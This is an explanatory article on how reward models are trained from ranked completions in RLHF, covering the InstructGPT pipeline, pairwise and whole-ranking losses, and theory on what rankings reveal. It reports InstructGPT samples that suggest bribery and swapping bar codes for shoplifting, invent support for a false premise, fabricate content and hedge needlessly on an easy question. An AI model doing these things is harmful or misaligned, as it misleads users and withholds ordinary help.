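# Training a reward model on ranked completions, and what a preference label leaves out

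## Why reward models are trained on comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores text. It takes a prompt (whatever a user has typed) and a completion (one full reply from a language model) and returns a single number. Developers train it to predict which completions people prefer, then use its scores to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and named the method in its announcement.

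In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives rewards for them and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned high rewards. For most of the field's history, the reward came from the task, such as the points in a video game or the distance a simulated robot had walked. Nobody can write a formula for how faithful a summary is or how tactful a reply is, so a reward model supplies the reward instead. The program being trained is called the policy, a term for any rule that chooses actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model and its action is the completion.

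### The three stages

RLHF starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gave the right name, then continued with other office-holders, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through RLHF and related training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

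In the first stage, developers collect prompts with good replies, called demonstrations, and train the base model to imitate them. In the second, that model produces several completions to the same prompt, people compare them, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. In the third, the policy writes completions to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards text that scores well. The third stage normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives one reason for the penalty, which is that a reward model is valid only over a certain range of texts, and its scores mean little once the policy's completions fall outside that range.

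The first stage, imitation training, rewards a model for putting high probability on the exact words of the demonstration. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this objective does not separate important errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. Imitation also needs someone who can produce the right behaviour, whereas comparison needs only someone who can recognise it. This advantage first drew researchers to the method in robotics, where few people can demonstrate how a one-legged machine should do a backflip but most can tell a good one from a bad one.

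According to Lambert, RLHF is now one of several methods developers use to train a model after the base model is finished. Developers also run reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI models now supply some of the comparisons that people used to make. RLHF and closely related methods still dominate training on preferences.

### Orders instead of marks

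Labellers, the people hired to judge completions, use numerical scales differently. If they score each completion out of ten, one may give a seven to anything competent while another reserves seven for the best work of the week. They may then give the same text a seven and a five even though they completely agree about its quality. If they are asked to choose between two completions instead, they may well pick the same one.

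Early experience partly supports this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on human judgements, and found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments with text, people also struggled to draw fine distinctions when they had to give an absolute number. Ziegler and colleagues report this in a footnote, without figures.

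Christiano and colleagues also tested reward models with the human judge replaced by a program that knew the true reward. They trained the models either on the program's comparisons or on the true reward totals. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard for a network to predict. On Atari video games, where the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of data was consistently better. These results concern what networks fit easily, so they would hold even if every labeller used the scale in the same way.

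The case for comparisons therefore assumes that people who score texts differently will still rank them the same way. The early papers on text give reasons for caution. Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts, where random guessing would produce agreement 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of these choices, but with their hired labellers on only 38% when judging positive sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, since many of the texts were near-duplicates from a single policy.

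Stiennon and colleagues put much more work into instructing their labellers and asked them to choose between two summaries, a task where random guessing would give 50% agreement. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. So two people on the same project preferred different summaries in roughly a quarter of comparisons.

Labellers can also agree for a bad reason. In the 2019 experiments, some labellers seem to have checked a summary's accuracy quickly by looking for sentences copied from the source, and the trained models then copied whole sentences. Labellers who share a shortcut like this will agree very often. Later studies of labellers have tested the assumption more rigorously than these first papers could.

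### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

To get from a pile of choices to a number for each completion, developers need a rule that links the two. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every item has a hidden, positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, which can be any number, positive or negative, a line of algebra gives:

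P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward gap is r(A) − r(B), and the logistic function turns it into the probability that people will choose A. The exponential of the gap gives the odds of that choice.

| Reward gap | Odds in favour of A | Chance that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Each additional unit of reward gap multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring completion is preferred by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A reward gap of 1 equals about 174 points on the usual Elo scale. Training starts with known preferences and looks for the scores that would have made them most probable.

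The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no predicted choice, as Lambert notes. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it where it is convenient. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A completion with a score of 2 may be excellent or dreadful. Its score means only that it should usually beat a completion with a score of 1. The labels are relative too. Lambert warns that the preferred completion is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

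A gap in reward also measures how predictably people choose one completion over another, not how strongly they prefer it. If 95 of 100 judges pick A, the fitted gap is about 3, whether those 95 found B a little clumsy or thought it could get someone killed.

The formula also implies that a judge's chance of picking the worse option falls toward zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their contractors answered at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of picking the better option at 95%, however large the gap. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, adopts the Bradley-Terry assumption but cautions that it can lead to poor inferences if real judges are irrational or biased in ways the assumption leaves out.

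*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo (2025), treats differences in preferences within a population as a key limitation of models of this kind. For example, if half the judges always want the short answer and half always want the long one, the fitted gap between their scores is zero, as it would be if no judge had a preference.

### A century of comparing

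Measuring things by comparing them is much older than machine learning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to build a scale from comparisons alone, whether of the heaviness of objects or the strength of opinions about capital punishment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952 as a statistical method for ranking items from paired comparisons. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce described choices among any number of options, where each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the total strength. In 1975 Robin Plackett treated a whole ranking as a series of such choices, first the best of all the items, then the best of those left, and so on. For two items, this Plackett-Luce model reduces to Bradley-Terry, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023).

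Researchers used human judgements in reinforcement learning well before 2017, but on a small scale. In TAMER, a person scored a program's actions and the program learned a reward model from the scores. Other researchers used comparisons, but in small problems with hand-designed features, or with simulated judges instead of people. Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep neural networks. Their judges compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically answered in three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. On the Atari games, 5,500 answers gave mixed results. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. Judges could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or declare two clips incomparable, which removed the comparison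 from the data.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models. Labellers picked the best of four texts, and the loss followed Luce's rule. For a simple stylistic task, 5,000 of these choices were enough to produce a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues showed that feedback could make up for size. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, but preferred those from a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, in just 43%. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general requests, and ChatGPT followed from it.

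### When the best completion does not do what the user asked

A model that summarises forum posts may do it well or badly, but it can always attempt the task. An assistant that takes any request will sometimes get one that it should not or cannot fulfil. Zhu and colleagues credit RLHF with several of ChatGPT's skills, including rejecting inappropriate requests, admitting mistakes and challenging false premises. Judging replies of this kind requires a few distinctions.

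A safe refusal is a completion that declines a request instead of giving harmful or made-up content. For example, when someone describes a mushroom from the garden and asks whether it is safe to fry, the completion declines to judge from a description and suggests showing the mushroom to a local expert.

Safe refusals come in two kinds. In a harm refusal, the model declines because the request is harmful, such as when a user asks for a fake text message from a bank to trick an aunt into revealing her card PIN. In an abstention, the model declines because it lacks the knowledge or the means to do the task, as in the mushroom example. If a tenant types "summarise the attached lease" but forgets to attach it, a completion that points out the missing file and asks for the text is also an abstention.

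Hallucinated compliance is a completion that appears to do what the user asked but has made-up content. If the user makes the same request, still without a file, the completion lists a monthly rent of £950, two months' notice and a ban on pets.

Suppose a labeller sees both replies to the tenant and prefers the abstention. The dataset gains one binary preference label, with the abstention as winner and the summary as loser. The labeller may have chosen the abstention because the rent in the summary was invented, the tenant might act on it, and the abstention at least explains how to get a real summary, but the label includes none of these reasons. Another labeller, choosing between two accurate summaries of a real lease, prefers the one with the tidier second sentence and produces a label of the same form. So does a third, who fails to notice that there was no file and picks the invented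 summary because it looks more helpful.

Some projects have asked labellers for more than which completion they prefer. Lambert notes that in early work at Anthropic, labellers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced it to a binary signal before training the reward model.

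## Training a reward model on ranked completions, step by step

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the InstructGPT models, which became the default on the company's API. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built them from its earlier model GPT-3. Newer models have since replaced them, but most developers still train reward models in much the same way, and the paper is detailed enough for a reader to follow the process from the first prompt to the finished score.

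### Collecting the rankings

The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. Customers typed 26,584 of them into the Playground, a web page for trying out early versions of InstructGPT, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal details, and took no more than 200 prompts from any one user. Nearly half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story. Open questions made up 12%, and requests to summarise a text or answer questions about it made up about 7%.

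None of these models could fulfill some requests. One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to illustrate real usage asks for a Google search for "cowboy" and its results. InstructGPT could not search the web, so it had to either decline or make up the results.

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to do the labelling. For each prompt, a labeller received between 4 and 9 completions, most of them from models that had been through imitation training only. The labeller first gave each completion a mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all the completions from best to worst. Two completions of similar quality could share a rank. To save money, OpenAI assigned most of the comparisons to only one labeller each.

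The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings, not on the marks or the yes-or-no answers. They also dropped tied pairs, which Christiano and colleagues had counted as half a vote for each side.

### Cutting a ranking into pairs

A ranking of K completions contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Four completions give six pairs and nine give 36. The whole training set yields roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

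OpenAI asked for rankings because they are quicker to collect. A labeller can rank nine completions after reading each one once, whereas judging the 36 possible pairs separately would take 72 readings. But the pairs in a ranking are not independent evidence. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, and nobody checks whether the labeller would have picked A if shown only those two. And if a labeller misses an invented fact in one of the nine completions, up to eight pairs may have the wrong winner.

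Developers can also fit the Plackett-Luce model to the whole ranking, as the makers of the Starling chatbots did, according to Lambert. Splitting the ranking into pairs is much more common.

### Turning a language model into a reward model

The last layer of a language model converts the network's internal state into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer with one that produces a single number. Lambert explains that in current software, the new layer usually reads the internal state at the final token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole completion. The rest of the network keeps what it learned as a language model, so it can already process text and only has to learn which texts people prefer.

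In the main description, the reward model starts from the supervised model, the GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to imitate demonstrations. According to the appendix, however, the team started the final reward model, mostly for historical reasons, from a version of GPT-3 that it had trained on nine public language datasets. Starting from the supervised model or from plain GPT-3 gave similar results.

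The policies came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and a single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored them all. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could potentially predict preferences better, but its training was less stable. This made it a poor starting point for the value function, which the researchers initialized as a copy of the reward model. PPO, OpenAI's reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the value function to estimate how much reward a policy can expect. Running both networks at 175 billion parameters would also have made the third stage require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies that were just as good.

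The largest policy was almost thirty times the size of the reward model that scored it. The reward model also had no search engine to check a completion with, and it had a reference text only if the prompt contained one.

### The loss for one pair

Training needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the labels. For a winner w and a loser l, InstructGPT's loss is:

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

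The function σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. If the two scores are equal, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.05 if the preferred completion scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

The gradient gives the effect of a small change in each score. If d is the reward gap, r(w) − r(l), then:

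- gradient for the winner's score: −σ(−d)
- gradient for the loser's score: +σ(−d)

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount. That amount, σ(−d), is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller preferring the loser. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the model gave the winner a 95% chance, and 0.95 when it gave the winner a 5% chance. The size of the push depends only on the gap between the scores, so the labeller's reasons don't affect it.

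Training cannot set a score directly, however. It changes the network's weights, which all completions share. In terms of the weights, the gradient for one pair is:

∇loss = −σ(−d) × (∇r(w) − ∇r(l))

Changing the weights to raise the score of one abstention will usually raise the scores of similarly worded abstentions on other prompts. Developers rely on this because the reward model must score millions of texts that no labeller has read. But labels on a few abstentions can therefore change the scores of many others.

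### Keeping each prompt's pairs together

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training pairs too closely and doing worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each completion belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through the dataset, so the network adjusts its weights to the same text eight separate times. This repetition caused the overfitting, much as extra passes through the data did with these reward models.

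The researchers solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network scores each of the K completions once. The program then works out every reward gap from those K scores, averages the losses and uses the average in one update:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] × (sum over all pairs of log σ(r(w) − r(l)))

Accuracy on new comparisons improved a great deal. Training also took less compute, since a ranking of nine needs nine passes through the network, while processing the pairs separately would take 36, counting one for each pair. Lambert points out that the averaging also keeps prompts with more completions from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine completions would count six times as much as a prompt with four, only because it yields six times as many pairs.

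Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. The reward model went through the training set once, in about 520 updates. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference, but a second pass through the data quickly made the model worse.

After training, the researchers added a constant to every score so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done with reference summaries. A positive score therefore means the reward model rates a completion above the average demonstration.

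### A ranking of four completions

Suppose a prompt asks for the title and year of an obscure researcher's first paper. The labeller receives four completions and ranks them from best to worst:

1. a correct answer
2. an abstention, which admits to not knowing and suggests checking the researcher's publication list
3. a fabricated citation, with a plausible title and year
4. off-topic text

Partway through training, the reward model gives them scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The ranking yields six pairs.

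| Winner | Loser | Reward gap | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Abstention | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Correct answer | Fabrication | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| Correct answer | Off-topic text | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Abstention | Fabrication | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Abstention | Off-topic text | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Fabrication | Off-topic text | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

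The mean loss is 0.228. All six pairs are already in the right order, so an update will mostly widen the gaps between scores. The pair of the abstention and the fabrication changes the model most, because their scores are closest together and the model still assigns a 38% probability to the wrong choice. The scores of the correct answer and the off-topic text are so far apart that their pair has almost no effect.

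Suppose the labeller does not look up the paper, finds the fabricated citation convincing and ranks it second. This reverses only one of the six pairs, in which the fabrication now wins although its score is 0.5 lower. That pair's loss rises from 0.474 to 0.974, and the mean rises to 0.311. The next table shows the total push on each completion, divided by six because the loss is an average.

| Completion | Current score | Net push if the abstention ranks second | Net push if the fabrication ranks second |
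|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2.0 | +0.083 | +0.083 |
| Abstention | 1.0 | +0.038 | −0.129 |
| Fabrication | 0.5 | −0.063 | +0.104 |
| Off-topic text | −1.0 | −0.058 | −0.058 |

With the second ranking, the loss pushes the fabrication's score up more strongly than the correct answer's, and pushes the abstention's score down more strongly than the off-topic text's, even though the labeller still put the correct answer first and the off-topic text last. The loss gives more weight to labels that contradict the reward model's current scores. The model had already learned the first and last positions fairly well, but the fabrication's win over the abstention contradicts its scores.

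The calculation uses only the scores and the ranking. Whether the cited paper exists affects it only through the labeller's judgement. If the labeller is fooled, no other part of the training will correct the mistake unless another labeller catches a similar one on another prompt.

### How well the reward model predicted its labellers

Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups to test whether the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular people. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The reward models picked the labeller's preferred completion 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the time for those in the held-out group. Random guessing would score 50%, and no reward model could reach 100% because labellers disagree among themselves.

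The small drop between the two figures suggests that the reward models learned preferences that the group largely shared. But all the labellers had been through the same hiring process and had the same instructions, so the drop is weaker evidence about other people's preferences. The figures are also averages over every kind of comparison, so a reward model could pick the preferred completion in 72% of all pairs and still do much better or worse on pairs where one completion abstains and the other makes something up.

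In the third stage, the policies wrote 256,000 completions to about 31,000 prompts. For InstructGPT, the researchers mixed in some ordinary training on GPT-3's original training text, because reinforcement learning alone had made the policy worse at several standard language tests.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-sized GPT-3.

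### Helpful in training, truthful in evaluation

OpenAI wanted its models to be helpful, truthful and harmless. These aims can conflict, and the labellers' instructions for resolving the conflict changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked completions for training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models.

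The evaluation instructions still allowed a labeller to choose the less truthful completion if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. In the example of the obscure researcher, a labeller who noticed that the citation was false would almost certainly rank the abstention higher under these rules. The reward model learned from rankings made under the training rules, where the same labeller might rank either completion higher, depending on whether they counted a false citation as help.

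Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting helpfulness second in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left for later. They expected the right amount of refusal to differ between applications and worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. In its announcement, OpenAI called reliable refusal an important open research problem.

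The published samples show some of the consequences. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested bribing an employee and switching bar codes. The researchers attribute its compliance to the priority on helpfulness. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it described theories from unnamed experts, including that the sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, but added that no hard evidence supported them. The researchers attribute this answer to the training data, which contained few prompts with false premises.

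InstructGPT can also hedge too much on simple questions. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a high-speed cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors involved. Its researchers suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to labellers to reward humility about what a model knows. Labellers may have ranked hedged answers higher as a result, and the reward model may have learned that preference. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour, so the sample does not show how common it was. But the pumpkin answer suggests how a preference that makes sense for hard questions can spread to easy ones. The label does not record why the cautious completion won, so the reward model may score caution higher in general.

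### What happened to made-up content

In OpenAI's evaluation, labellers marked whether each completion contained a hallucination, yes or no, as well as giving it an overall rating and answering other questions. The reward model's loss had no term for hallucination, so a fabricated completion lost reward only to the extent that labellers ranked it lower.

The hallucination question applied to closed-domain tasks, such as summarization, where everything in the completion should come from the prompt. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its completions on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An invented summary of a missing lease would count towards such a figure, but a false citation for an obscure researcher would not, because the prompt never contained the answer.

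InstructGPT was trained first to imitate demonstrations and then with the reward model, so comparing it with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of both stages. Comparing it with the supervised model, which was trained only on demonstrations, isolates the effect of the reward model. OpenAI's table of results, as reproduced in a third-party copy of the announcement, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the supervised model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. If those numbers are right, training on demonstrations removed most of the fabrication and reinforcement learning brought some of it back.

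This comparison needs some caution. The 17.2% for InstructGPT does not match the paper's 21%, so the two figures may come from different versions of the evaluation. A model can also avoid inventing things by writing very little, and the demonstrations that labellers wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. In a separate test of offensive language, the researchers suspected that the supervised model was producing very short or broken replies. Even so, the result is consistent with labellers putting helpfulness first, since they may prefer a fuller answer with a made-up detail to a thin one without.

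The results look quite different on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The test counts an answer such as "I have no comment" as true but uninformative. The appendix gives results for all three kinds of model. The last column below is the difference between the previous two.

| Model, 175 billion parameters | True | True and informative | True but uninformative |
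|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| Supervised model | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

The supervised model beat GPT-3 mostly by giving answers that were true but uninformative. InstructGPT gave hardly any of these and was right far more often. On these questions, then, training with the reward model made the policy more accurate and its answers more definite. The size of the gain is uncertain because language models scored the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated it.

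InstructGPT could still abstain. When instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, it gave true but uninformative answers about 30% of the time. Without that instruction, it almost always gave a substantive answer. This works well when the policy can answer correctly, as it evidently could for many of these questions. But a policy may be unable to give the correct title of an obscure paper, and one with the same tendency would then make up a title.

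### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert, the most common reward model is still a language model that outputs a single number, trained on pairs of completions with the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers usually still train on the data only once. The loss takes one line of code, and most of the effort goes into preparing and loading the data.

Several well-known projects have changed the loss, but none of the changes has become standard. Meta, for example, added a term for preference strength when it trained Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3. The most common practice is still to reduce graded preferences to a winner and a loser, as Anthropic did in its early work.

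The source of the comparisons has changed more. Human labels are expensive, so many developers now have a language model choose between completions. Lambert reproduces one of the early prompts for this, from a chat benchmark called MT-Bench. It instructs the judging model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour a completion because of its length or because it came first. The model writes a short explanation, then picks a winner or declares a tie.

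For the obscure researcher's paper, those criteria conflict. A fabricated citation is more detailed than an abstention and looks more relevant. Accuracy is the main criterion against it, but that helps only if the judging model can recognise the citation as false. The written explanation might show whether the model tried to check the citation. If the developers keep only the verdict, they lose that explanation and are left with the same kind of binary preference label that a person would have produced.

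Researchers have also worked on data quality. Lambert points to new collections of careful human judgements, such as HelpSteer2, and to data designed to counteract the biases of automatic judges, such as OffsetBias. He dates the start of a real academic literature on reward models to 2024. RewardBench, the first shared benchmark for these models, let researchers check whether such changes helped, and was followed by others such as RewardBench 2 (2025).

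Some developers now use generative reward models, which read the prompt and the completions and write an assessment, whereas a reward model like InstructGPT's outputs only a number. Training language models specifically for this job is an active area of research, but according to Lambert these models have tended to score below conventional reward models on benchmarks.

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can train a reward model without preferences. They use a program or an answer key to mark each completion as correct or incorrect, and an outcome reward model learns from these labels to estimate the chance that a new completion is correct. A process reward model does the same for each reasoning step, with labels for correct, neutral and incorrect steps. These labels reflect the truth much more directly than a labeller's preference does. But when the only labels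 are correct and incorrect, neither clearly fits an abstention. If developers mark everything except the right answer as incorrect, an honest "I don't know" gets the same label as a fabricated citation.

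## What the mathematics says a ranking can reveal

Developers can split a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, or fit the whole ranking at once. The choice affects how much a reward model learns from each ranking. With either method, rankings leave out some information, and collecting more rankings does not recover it.

### The probability of a whole ranking

In the Plackett-Luce model, a labeller picks the best of K completions, then the best of those left, until only one remains. If r(1) is the score of the completion ranked first, r(2) the score of the second, and so on, the probability of choice number k is:

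P(choice k) = exp(r(k)) / (exp(r(k)) + exp(r(k+1)) + … + exp(r(K)))

The probability of the ranking is the product of these terms for k = 1 to K − 1. With two completions there is only one choice, and its probability is exp(r(1)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2))). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(1)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(1) − r(2)))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability, so the losses for the separate choices add up. The four completions about the obscure researcher scored 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and a labeller who ranks them in that order makes three choices.

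| Labeller's choice | Chosen from | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | all four | 61% | 0.495 |
| Abstention | the remaining three | 57% | 0.555 |
| Fabrication | the last two | 82% | 0.201 |

The total loss is 1.252, which means that the reward model gave this ranking a probability of 29%.

The six pairwise losses for the same ranking add up to 1.365. That sum would be the correct loss if six labellers had each judged one pair without seeing the others' answers. Six separate judgements have 64 possible outcomes, but four completions have only 24 possible orders. The other 40 outcomes contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot express. If all four scores are equal, the pairwise calculation gives each order a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/24, so it assigns most of the probability to outcomes that cannot happen.

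Fitting the whole ranking does not help when the labeller is fooled. If the labeller ranks the fabricated citation second, the Plackett-Luce loss rises to 1.677 and pushes the abstention's score down more strongly than it pushes any of the other three scores up or down.

### Whole rankings against split pairs

Zhu and colleagues worked out what is lost when rankings are split into pairs. They assumed that labellers' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features of the prompt and completion. In a language model, those features would be the internal state that feeds the last layer. InstructGPT's training also changed that state, so the theory describes a simpler system. They also assumed short rankings and cited advice that people should rank no more than seven options, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked up to nine.

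Under these assumptions, both methods find the right weights given enough data covering all the relevant features. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, so quadrupling the rankings halves it. Splitting a ranking into pairs works because, in the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B is the Bradley-Terry probability, whatever else is on the list. Each pair is therefore a fair sample, even though pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

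With a large enough dataset, fitting whole rankings is more efficient than splitting them into pairs, meaning that its estimates vary less from one dataset to another. Zhu and colleagues checked this by simulation, using rankings of four and nine items and between 10 and 500 samples. Both methods converged, but fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors, and its advantage was greater for rankings of nine.

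*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that, under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking of at least 2m items yields m independent comparisons, taken from pairs that share no items. A ranking of nine items contains 36 pairs, but at most four of them can be chosen without repeating an item. The other pairs still add information, though less than their number suggests.

It took longer to prove that longer rankings help at all. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, list three earlier guarantees for learning from rankings, including Zhu and colleagues'. All three get worse as rankings get longer. This is odd, since a longer ranking contains everything in a shorter one, and the fault lay in the proofs. Lee and colleagues proved a bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

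shortfall ≲ (d / T) × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂ + … + 1/K_T)

Here d is the number of features, T is the number of rankings and K₁ to K_T are their lengths. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If every ranking has length K, the bound simplifies to d / √(TK), so moving from pairs to the same number of rankings of eight halves it. The result applies to an algorithm that chooses the most uncertain items to rank next, whereas OpenAI's labellers ranked whatever the models had written. The bound also counts a ranking of eight as one unit of data, although it takes a labeller much longer than a pair.

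Lee and colleagues ran their algorithm with whole rankings and with rankings split into pairs. They report that the split version took less computation and performed better in experiments, contrary to what the theory suggests. Splitting saves computation when the algorithm chooses what to rank, because it can calculate the uncertainty exactly with pairs but has to average over the possible orders with whole rankings.

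Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested reward models on simulated robots, with mixed results. They had a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rank three, four or five images of a robot arm by how far the task had progressed. They then trained reward models on the same kind of rankings, either whole or split into pairs. One of these two methods had the highest success rate in two of the three tasks, but neither did in all three. The best Plackett-Luce setting averaged 86% success, which somewhat overstates the method's performance because it is the best result from three ranking lengths.

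The disagreement may arise because the efficiency result describes the limit of very large datasets, or because people may not rank from the top down. If labellers instead discard the worst completion first, then the next worst, with probabilities that follow the same kind of rule in reverse, every pair still has its Bradley-Terry probability, but the Plackett-Luce formula gives the wrong probability for the full ranking. Splitting rankings into pairs loses some efficiency when the Plackett-Luce model is exactly right, but it can be safer when the model is wrong.

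### Why an accurate fit can still choose badly

A reward model that predicts its data well can still lead a policy to choose poorly. Zhu and colleagues proved this with a problem that has only four possible actions. They fitted a reward model by maximum likelihood, the principle behind InstructGPT's loss, and had the policy choose the highest-scoring action. On average, the policy earned at least 0.1 units of reward less than the best action, however many comparisons the reward model was fitted to.

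A reward model can overrate completions that labellers rarely see. Suppose labellers compare completions A and B a thousand times, while C appears only once and beats B because someone clicked the wrong button. C never loses a comparison, so the best fit gives it as high a score as the method permits. The reward model then predicts all 1,001 comparisons about as well as any model could, but a policy that maximises this score will produce C every time.

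Zhu and colleagues' measure of accuracy also gives little weight to differences that the data rarely covers. Their remedy, which they call pessimism, is to subtract a margin from each score, with a larger margin where comparisons are scarce. The policy's shortfall then shrinks as data accumulates. They see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a rough version of pessimism.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With a limited dataset, many different policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that strongly favour actions that never appear in the data.

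### Near-certain preferences

A large set of labels can also contain little information about the comparison that matters. Suppose A beats C in 99% of comparisons and B beats C in 98%, but nobody has compared A with B. The Bradley-Terry model infers the difference between A's and B's scores from how each differs from C's, and predicts that people will prefer A to B 67% of the time.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that this prediction is fragile. If A's win rate against C is 98.01% instead of 99%, the chance that A beats B drops to 50%. If it is 99.99%, the chance rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints about 96% here, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Those two win rates differ by only about two losses in 100 comparisons with C. An easy win over a terrible completion is therefore very weak evidence of how two good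 ones compare.

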